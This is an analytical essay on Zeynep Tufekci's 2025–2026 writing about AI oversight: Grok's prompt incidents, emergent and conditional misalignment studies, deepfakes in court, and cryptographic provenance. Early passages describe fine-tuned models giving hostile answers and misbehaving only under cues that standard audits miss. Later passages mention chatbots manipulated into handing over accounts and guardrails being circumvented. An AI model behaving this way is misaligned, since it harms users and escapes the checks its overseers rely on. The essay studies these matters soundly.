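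Nature Asia's *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026) reports that the retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20 percent of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code. The original model gave no such answers. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

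Tufekci describes the fine-tuning as being on "an unrelated aspect", which is accurate about the subject but leaves out the control experiments. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the examples presented insecure code as educational. Retraining alone therefore did not cause the effect. One interpretation is that the model learned to play an assistant who harms people, and kept playing that role on other subjects.

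The follow-up is more troubling for anyone who has to inspect these systems. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tried three remedies:

- mixing harmless examples into the bad ones;
- training on harmless examples afterwards;
- adding a note to the training prompts that presents the bad behaviour as acceptable, so that the model is less likely to generalise from it.

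All three reduced or removed the problem on the usual test questions, but misaligned answers returned when the researchers made the questions resemble the training material. When insecure code made up a fifth of the training mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time on the standard test, but 22.3 percent of the time when a system prompt told it to format its answer as Python code. Another version was trained on recipes, a fifth of them fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. Even the "educational" training, which had seemed safe in the original study, produced misalignment in GPT-4.1 when the prompts contained similar cues.

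These were small, artificial experiments, and the remedies did help. Still, an auditor running a standard set of questions could approve a model that misbehaves in a situation nobody thought to test. An auditor who could see the training data would at least have some idea of what else to test. The study is weaker evidence about Grok's behavior in July, because fine-tuning changes a model's weights, whereas xAI attributed that behavior to Grok's instructions.

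### What publishing the prompts achieved

Tufekci does not propose a law in either Grok column. The closest thing to a remedy in 2025 came from xAI itself, which promised in May to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, stop employees from changing prompts without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

xAI did publish the prompts, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) confirms. This had some value. The Verge was able to report the new line about politically incorrect claims on 7 July, the day before the outburst. But nobody outside had the power to stop the change, and the line may not have been the cause.

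Willison's best guess on 10 July was that this published line and another about media bias had caused the trouble. Tufekci gave her readers much the same explanation a day later. xAI then apologised and gave a different explanation. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a code update late on 7 July had brought outdated instructions back into use for 16 hours. One described Grok as not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Others were to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. xAI said Grok had responded to hateful threads with matching hatred.

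Willison checked the history of the published prompts and did not find the instructions xAI now blamed. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and he urged the company to automate this. The disclosure was therefore incomplete in the week it mattered most and, if xAI is right, it misled informed outsiders about the cause. xAI says it identified the lines responsible through experiments, but nobody outside the company could check them. Tufekci's July column thus became an example of what she had feared in May.

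Grok 4, which xAI launched on 9 July, sometimes searched X for Musk's views before answering a controversial question, without any written instruction to do so. Users discovered this because the searches were visible. xAI said the model had no opinion of its own and so looked for its maker's. The company then added a line telling Grok to rely on independent analysis, and posted the change on GitHub.

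An effective disclosure rule would have to cover every standing instruction the live system receives, with dates, and let someone outside the company check the published copy against the instructions in use. Tufekci does not ask for this in these columns; it is an inference from her argument and from the researcher access she wanted at Facebook.

### Laws and lawsuits since then

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, would have covered some of xAI's other lapses. Platformer noted that in May 2025 xAI missed its own deadline for publishing a finished safety framework, and Willison complained that Grok 4 arrived without a model card, which describes a model and its testing. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, issue a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. But the law is mainly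 about catastrophes, such as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. A night of antisemitic posts falls well below that threshold, and the law does not require anyone to publish a system prompt.

The European Union's rules come closer to addressing Tufekci's concerns. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, which is directly relevant to "garbage in". Makers of the most powerful models must also assess risks and report serious incidents. Companies can meet these duties by following a code of practice, and xAI signed its safety chapter. Under that chapter, companies submit a report on each model that includes the system prompt. However, the report goes to the EU's AI Office, not the public, and an official reading it would be unlikely to catch a change that lasted 16 hours.

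Regulators have acted against Grok mostly over what it produced. In July 2025 Turkey blocked some of its content for insulting the country's president, which shows that governments can also use their power over chatbots to protect themselves. In January 2026 Britain's Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations after users had Grok make sexualised images of real people. An item in NYU Stern's *Quick Takes* that month called the episode another example of the need for international regulation. The Commission is asking whether X assessed the risks before adding Grok's features to its platform, and the same question about a deployer's duties would apply to a new prompt.

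American states have sued OpenAI over different harms. Florida sued in June 2026 and eight attorneys general followed on 14 October, Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The eight allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, and that OpenAI presented it as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. The courts have not yet ruled on the allegations.

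Tufekci wrote in July 2025 that companies design chatbots to be liked, that the flattery keeps people using them, and that there were reports of breakdowns and suicides among users who had spiralled into delusion. She did not say who should be liable for these harms. Her Grok columns do not mention the EU's rules, and they predate SB 53 and the 2026 investigations.

She has since cited a case that does settle liability. *Dr. Zeynep Tufekci Clarifies A.I* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes from her Times column of 30 June 2026, "The Unstoppable Force of A.I. Hype Is Meeting One Immovable Fact". In it she recalls that Air Canada's chatbot mistakenly promised a customer a refund, and that the customer sued and won. A Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, without needing an AI law to do so. The ruling is a small, concrete example of her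 2016 point that institutions cannot outsource their responsibilities to machines.

### "Plausibility engines" and the proofs of 2026

Both columns rest on Tufekci's view that large language models generate whatever output seems most plausible given their data. In July 2025 she wrote that they are not "truth seekers or reasoning machines" but "plausibility engines". Even a model trained only on the best science would produce some plausible but false statements. She made the same point to radiologists at their annual meeting later that year, saying that the models have no true or false built in, according to Health Data Management's *A tech observer says we're thinking about AI in the wrong way*.

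She still held this view in June 2026. NextDraft's *A Plausible Argument* quotes her calling it "an essential, inescapable fact" that large language models are not reasoning machines. Her leading example was Meta's AI customer service, which scammers had talked into handing over more than 20,000 Instagram accounts. She made an exception for "formal or verifiable domains" such as coding, where an automated process can check whether the output works.

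Four months later AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of small logical conditions. It held that the time needed to solve the hardest cases must grow exponentially with the number of values. OpenAI's AI disproved this in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Anthropic published its own refutation and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

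Her exception covers checking the proofs, since mathematics is about as formal as a domain can be and a computer can reject a plausible but false proof. It does not explain how the models found them. If models could "only assess which answers are probable" from their training data, as she wrote in June, their natural output would have been that no such algorithm exists, as most of the literature assumed. A single error can also invalidate a long proof. If each step of a thousand-step argument had an independent 99 percent chance of being right, the whole argument would be correct about once in 23,000 attempts. A system that succeeds more often must be far more reliable at each step or able to find and repair its mistakes, which most people would call reasoning.

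Developers have also changed how they train models. Many now use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In subjects where answers can be checked this way, something like true and false is built into training. "Plausibility engine" is out of date as a general account of what the models can do, but it remains a useful warning about confident answers that nobody has checked. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 mathematics manuscripts it posted in October 2026 because of a sign error.

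This does little to weaken her case for oversight. A hidden instruction to promote a false claim about South Africa would be no more acceptable in a chatbot that reasoned well, and the chatbot would probably persuade more people. Flattery and bad medical advice are still harmful when they come from a model that can prove theorems. The *Executive Summary* from her research group, the AI and Society Lab at Princeton, argues that AI may cause social havoc whether or not it displaces people from most jobs.

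Her predictions about work are more open to doubt. She argued in June that surgeons, customer service staff and fourth-grade teachers are safe because nobody can check their work automatically. If the reasoning that models learn on checkable problems carries over to other kinds, more jobs will be at risk than she predicts, and a government that relied on her prediction would be unprepared for the disruption she wants it to take seriously.

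## Deepfakes, proof and the limits of government, August 2025 to December 2026

A month after her second Grok column, Tufekci turned from what chatbots generate by themselves to the fakes people make with AI. In early August 2025 the television host Chris Cuomo shared a deepfake video of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic member of Congress, telling the House that a jeans advertisement with the actress Sydney Sweeney was racist. Ocasio-Cortez, who had never made the speech, told Cuomo to use his "critical thinking skills".

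In *The AOC deepfake was terrible. The proposed solution is delusional*, which the Times ran on 11 August, Tufekci (2025) agreed that Cuomo should have checked. But she considered it delusional to believe that critical thinking or "media literacy" will let people spot fake videos. She thought both were already inadequate and would soon be useless. Telltale glitches such as extra fingers are getting rarer, and forgers can look for them too. A fake costs so little to make that a forger can generate a batch and post only the best.

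Her opening example doesn't fit this argument very well, because ordinary care would have been enough to expose the fake. Congress publishes its members' speeches, as she points out, so Cuomo could have checked within minutes. *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact* (Pfefferkorn, 2025), a reply to the column, adds that the video was prominently labeled as AI-generated. Tufekci denies only that viewers can tell a fake by looking. She does want them to take care, by finding a reputable source that can confirm the event, and Elon News Network's *Sociologist warns Elon students about AI's social impact during Baird Lecture* (2026) reports that she later encouraged students to think critically and verify things before sharing them.

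Tufekci expected deepfakes to cause the worst trouble outside politics. They had done less damage in elections than many people had feared, because partisans already believed much cruder fakes. But a man caught on camera scratching his neighbour's car could call the video a deepfake, or make one showing somebody else doing it, and most people have no staff to help them prove what happened.

### Officials as judges of truth

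Tufekci argues against having the government judge what is true, even if viewers cannot judge for themselves. Her example is a 2021 bill from Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. It would have let the health secretary define health misinformation, and made platforms liable for spreading it by limiting Section 230, the law that protects them from lawsuits over what their users post. Tufekci sympathised with the impulse, but objected that scientists revise their views and that, if the bill had passed, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a prominent opponent of vaccines, would have held that power in 2025.

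The bill was narrower than she suggests, covering only misinformation that a platform's algorithm promoted during a public health emergency. But the health secretary also declares those emergencies, so her objection stands. Her objection applies to officials who rule on whether a claim is true, not to disclosure rules like those she has wanted for political advertising since 2012, because an official can enforce such rules without deciding whether an advertisement is accurate.

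She also fears that governments will install more surveillance devices and then write rules of evidence that only their own recordings can satisfy. The rules might concern provenance or the chain of custody (the record of who has held the evidence). Courts would then accept footage from a police camera but might reject a bystander's phone video.

She doesn't name any government that has proposed this, and American law is currently closer to the opposite. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party has to offer only enough evidence to support a finding that a video is what the party claims. A witness who was there can often provide it. Since 2017, Rule 902 has also let a qualified person, who need not work for the government, certify a digital copy by its fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file.

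### How the courts have coped

Riana Pfefferkorn, a former litigator now at Stanford, wrote one of the first law articles on deepfakes as evidence, in 2020. She agreed with much of Tufekci's column but not with its prediction of chaos in the courts. Judges have always dealt with forgeries, and attempts to slip deepfakes into evidence seemed to be rare and easy to expose. In Washington, Pennsylvania and California, several people had tried and failed to dismiss genuine, incriminating videos as fake, a tactic that the law professors Danielle Citron and Bobby Chesney call the "liar's dividend".

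The committee that advises the federal courts on evidence had debated the problem since October 2023. In May 2025 it decided that no change was necessary yet, but kept a draft Rule 901(c) in reserve. Under the draft, someone who calls an item an AI fabrication must first present evidence that could support such a finding. If they do, the other side must show that the item is more likely than not authentic, which is a higher standard than usual.

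This would not create the government monopoly Tufekci fears, because genuine videos would not need an official certificate. It would do less for the man falsely accused of scratching a car, who might have to pay a forensic analyst before the judge would consider his objection. Axios' *Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence* (2025) reports a shortage of such analysts.

In June 2026 Starling Lab (2026), a research centre that works on authenticating digital records, reported that the federal debate about how to respond was continuing and that Pfefferkorn still thought courts had the tools they needed. A new evidence rule usually takes more than two years to pass through public comment, the Supreme Court and Congress, so Rule 901(c) could hardly have taken effect by December 2026. A separate proposal, Rule 707, covers evidence that a party openly presents as a machine's output, not fakes.

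The California case *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, in which the plaintiffs submitted a deepfake of a witness as real testimony, gives some support to both sides. *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*, by Heaton, Cleary and Navin, recounts that Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the witness's face barely moved and that her mannerisms seemed to repeat. The court caught the fake, as Pfefferkorn would expect, but by spotting the kind of glitch that Tufekci says is disappearing. Pfefferkorn also suggested that legal ethics rules might be keeping fakes out, but those rules bind lawyers, and these plaintiffs were representing themselves.

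Nobody can count the fakes that judges missed. Courts have avoided chaos so far, but the absence of chaos is weaker evidence about small disputes, where neither side can afford an expert.

### How a camera can sign a photograph

Tufekci instead proposes technology that would let anyone prove where a recording came from without relying on the government's word. She lists four promising tools but leaves the details for another time.

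The first is a hardware token that uses public-key cryptography. Its owner has two mathematically linked keys, a private key that makes signatures and a public key that checks them. Working out the private key from the public one would take impossibly long. The token, often a small USB device, keeps the private key inside and signs on request. A secure enclave does a similar job within a phone or camera. It is a walled-off part of the processor that holds a key the device's other software cannot read.

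Suppose a camera takes a 12-megapixel photograph of a scratched car. Each pixel has three numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue, so the picture is 36 million numbers. The camera puts them through a hash function, which reduces a file of any size to a fingerprint, usually 256 ones and zeros long. The enclave signs this fingerprint with the camera's private key, and the camera saves the signature with the photo. Anyone who receives the photo can calculate the fingerprint again and use the public key to check that the signature matches.

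Now suppose someone changes the red value of one pixel from 200 to 201, a difference nobody could see. About half of the 256 digits in the fingerprint change, and the signature no longer matches. The forger can't make a new signature without the private key. The chance that a different picture has the original fingerprint is one in 2^256, or roughly one in 10^77.

The signature proves that the picture has not changed since a particular key signed it. It cannot prove that the scene was real, because a camera pointed at a good screen will sign a photograph of a deepfake, and it cannot show who scratched the car. Its reliability also depends on the camera's maker. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its cameras after a photographer got the camera to sign an image it had not taken. Cropping or compressing a photo also breaks the match, so a failed match does not prove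 fraud.

Zero-knowledge proofs help with that last problem, and they are the tool that best addresses Tufekci's fear of surveillance. They let someone prove a statement is true without revealing anything else. A newspaper could prove that a blurred photo came from a signed original without releasing the original. A witness to police violence could prove that her video came from a genuine camera without revealing which one.

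A distributed ledger is a record that many computers hold and update together, so no single party can secretly change it. Posting a photo's fingerprint there proves that the photo existed by the date of posting, but a fake posted that day would get the same date.

### Provenance standards and AI labels

This work was further along than Tufekci's one sentence suggests. Pfefferkorn points to an industry standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, whose backers include Adobe, Canon, Microsoft and Nikon. Several cameras already use the standard. These cameras are expensive, so most of their users are probably professionals. Groups such as WITNESS and OpenArchive are building tools that help people in dangerous places preserve evidence on their phones.

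Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, thinks deepfakes are a solvable problem and wants C2PA to become normal. He compares its adoption to the web's move from HTTP to the secure HTTPS. People now distrust a banking site without a secure connection, he told Fortune (2025), and could learn to be just as sceptical of images without proof of origin.

The comparison is useful, but a bank controls its own website, while billions of people take photographs, many on old phones. As long as most genuine pictures have no signature, distrusting unsigned ones will hurt the people with the cheapest equipment. It could also lead to something like the courtroom Tufekci fears, because police departments can afford cameras that sign their pictures.

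HTTPS also relies on companies that vouch for websites. In 2011 hackers broke into one of them, the Dutch firm DigiNotar, and issued a false certificate for Google that someone then used to spy on people in Iran. Somebody also has to decide which camera makers' signatures to trust, and Tufekci doesn't say who. Her objection to a single arbiter would apply to an industry body as well as a ministry, so she might want several independent lists of trusted makers.

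Bores also pointed out that some of the worst deepfakes are sexual images of real people, including schoolgirls, which can do harm even when clearly labeled. Provenance does not help these victims. Congress instead made publishing such images a crime in the Take It Down Act of 2025, which also gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. Tufekci's objection to the Klobuchar bill does not apply to this law, because no official has to decide what is true about the world.

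Other laws require AI-generated content to be marked. California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers of generative AI to put hidden markers in the images, video and audio their systems make, and to offer users a visible label and a free detection tool. Legislators postponed its start from January to August 2026. They also required large platforms to show users any provenance data, starting in 2027, and camera makers to offer signing on new devices, starting in 2028. The European Union's AI Act contains a similar duty to mark AI output, originally due to take effect in August 2026.

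Invisible watermarks sometimes help identify fakes. In July 2026 a fake photograph of Senator Mitch McConnell on life support spread widely, and detection tools eventually identified it by its watermark, according to Schellmann and Kshirsagar's *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* (2026). But this worked only because the forger used a generator that adds watermarks, and someone running an open-weight model can remove the code that adds them. This limit follows from Tufekci's argument about DeepSeek, and it is a reason to put more effort into signing real pictures than into labelling false ones.

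Detectors that work without a watermark have been unreliable. The Deepfake-Eval-2024 benchmark tested them on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. On a standard measure of how well a detector separates real from fake, the leading open-source systems scored 45 to 50 percent lower than on older academic tests. Commercial detectors did better but fell short of human forensic analysts. Both the fakes and the detectors have improved since, so the exact figures are out of date.

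Wihbey argues in *In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More Than Ever* that technical measures are vital but futile unless institutions recover too. Tufekci's column supports this more than its closing list of tools suggests. A digital signature can show that a photo came from a certain newspaper's camera, but readers still have to decide whether to trust the newspaper.

### Good-enough AI and the loss of proof

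On 2 December 2025 Tufekci put deepfakes into a wider theory in her NeurIPS keynote, *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?* In her abstract, she argues that both optimists and pessimists pay too much attention to AGI. She compares them to people who saw early cars as "horseless carriages" and asked whether a car was faster than a horse, and so missed what would happen once millions of people had one.

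She had already developed this idea in a February 2025 lecture at MIT on Artificial Good-Enough Intelligence. The Tech (2025) reports that she said cars beat horses because they were easier to get, not because they were faster. She thinks AI can likewise transform a society without matching a skilled person.

Her explanation is that people often rely on difficulty as proof. A thoughtful cover letter used to take perhaps two hours, so an applicant who sent one was probably interested in the job. When AI can write 200 such letters in an afternoon, employers learn nothing from them. Yin's notes on the keynote, *Invited talk*, record Tufekci's prediction that employers will go back to hiring through personal networks and elite universities. Making letters easier to write could therefore make hiring less fair, even if no one intends it.

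Yin lists five kinds of proof that Tufekci thinks AI is destroying: proof of effort, authenticity, accuracy, sincerity and humanity. Homework and cover letters used to prove effort, and video used to prove authenticity. Polished, well-cited prose was a sign of accuracy, but a worthless paper can now look as professional as a good one. Chatbots also say "I" and flatter their users without meaning it.

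Tufekci fears for democracy because people who can no longer tell what is real may ask for cameras everywhere. Klenske (2025) reports in *Why Everyone is Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI* that she told radiologists that week that her nightmare was "less Terminator and more Big Brother". Some teachers already make students write essays on camera to show that they did the work themselves. Cryptography matters to her because it might restore proof without surveillance.

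She also predicted that AI companies would turn to advertising, because selling coding agents would not bring in enough to justify their valuations. The companies would then have a reason to design chatbots that keep people talking and win their trust. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT about two months later. Her old case against Facebook therefore applies more to chatbots than it did when they ran mainly on subscriptions.

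The abstract calls for "extensive technological, regulatory, and societal effort" but does not name a specific regulation. Yin's notes say Tufekci wanted technological solutions instead of nostalgia or prohibition. In 2018 and 2023, by contrast, she had called for outright bans on some kinds of surveillance.

### Did printing cause the deadliest wars?

To show how dangerous such a transition can be, Tufekci says in the abstract that printing led to religious wars that killed proportionally more people than all later major wars and pandemics combined. In the talk, according to Yin, she said that about a third of the German population died.

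The larger claim is wrong for the world as a whole. Estimates of deaths in the Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648 range from about 4.5 to 8 million, mostly from disease and hunger, and the French religious wars killed perhaps 2 to 4 million more. Even the higher figures total 12 million, about 2 percent of a world population of roughly 550 million. The Second World War killed 70 to 85 million people, more than 3 percent of a population of 2.3 billion.

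She may be right for Germany alone. A third is a high estimate, and many historians now prefer a figure closer to a fifth, but the two world wars together killed less than a fifth of Germans.

The role of printing is also uncertain. Pamphlets helped Martin Luther's ideas spread, but the Thirty Years' War began more than 160 years after Gutenberg printed his Bible, and Catholic France fought on the side of Protestant Sweden. The history supports the more modest claim that cheap copying can help break up an established order in ways the technology's first supporters did not expect. The Catholic Church, for example, had welcomed the press as a way to print more Bibles and indulgences.

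### What she asked for in 2026

Tufekci gave the Baird Lecture at Elon University in North Carolina on 12 March 2026. She told students not to believe anyone who said AI was too big to do anything about, because societies had regulated very complex technologies before. Elon News Network reports that she wanted government policy to create "the right incentives". According to Elon University's *Zeynep Tufekci encourages Elon students to ask ‘tough questions’ about artificial intelligence* (2026), she also thought it was possible to verify videos in a way compatible with democracy and privacy, but said the technologies for this were "just barely developed".

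In a more concrete example, she said a scammer could search Instagram for students on holiday, clone their voices and leave their parents messages asking for $800. "Nobody's investigating this," she said. Fraud is already a crime, so stopping such scams depends more on investigators than on a new law.

She was more explicit about regulation in a London lecture on 4 June. The Fulbright Commission, which organised the lecture, reports in *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares about AI?* (2026) that she urged governments to mandate AI guardrails and said digital regulation had support from both American parties. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote in July 2025 to drop a proposed ban on state AI regulation is good evidence of that support. But that December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so support in Congress may not be enough.

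In the same lecture she criticised Europe's GDPR for reducing a public crisis to individual consent. The first of her 2018 data rules had been opt-in consent, though she had already proposed going further. She now compared the problem to pollution, saying that companies pollute the digital world and nobody makes them clean it up. The comparison could support fines or liability, though neither appears in the organiser's summary. She also warned that people might end up using iris scans to prove they are human, which would give a few technology companies billions of biometric records.

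Her Times column of 30 June, "The Unstoppable Force of A.I. Hype Is Meeting One Immovable Fact", is mainly about jobs and proposes no law. It relies on her "plausibility engine" view, which the mathematical proofs of that autumn made much harder to defend. The column also complicates her request for guardrails. In the abridged version, the Oman Observer's *Don't get misled about AI, stop freaking out* (2026), she explains that companies steer models with human ratings, which teach the models to flatter people, and with system prompts, which lose influence as a conversation gets longer.

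She then turns to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, whose safeguards users reportedly got around soon after release. The American government cited this to justify its June restrictions on foreigners' access. Anthropic replied that no guardrail is insurmountable, which Tufekci writes is "exactly the point."

If every guardrail can fail, a law that only requires guardrails will not achieve much. Tufekci herself mentions a better option, which she calls "digital cages". These are conventional software that companies are building to surround the model and check its results. She concedes that they could in theory make most jobs more like coding, which is hard to reconcile with her claim in the same column that no upgrade will let the models do most human jobs without disasters.

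A regulator could also require the cages. To prevent another theft like the one at Instagram, a rule could bar anyone who deploys a model from letting it transfer an account until separate software, which persuasion can't affect, has confirmed the owner's identity. Tufekci doesn't propose such a rule, but it would fit her argument better than a general demand for guardrails.
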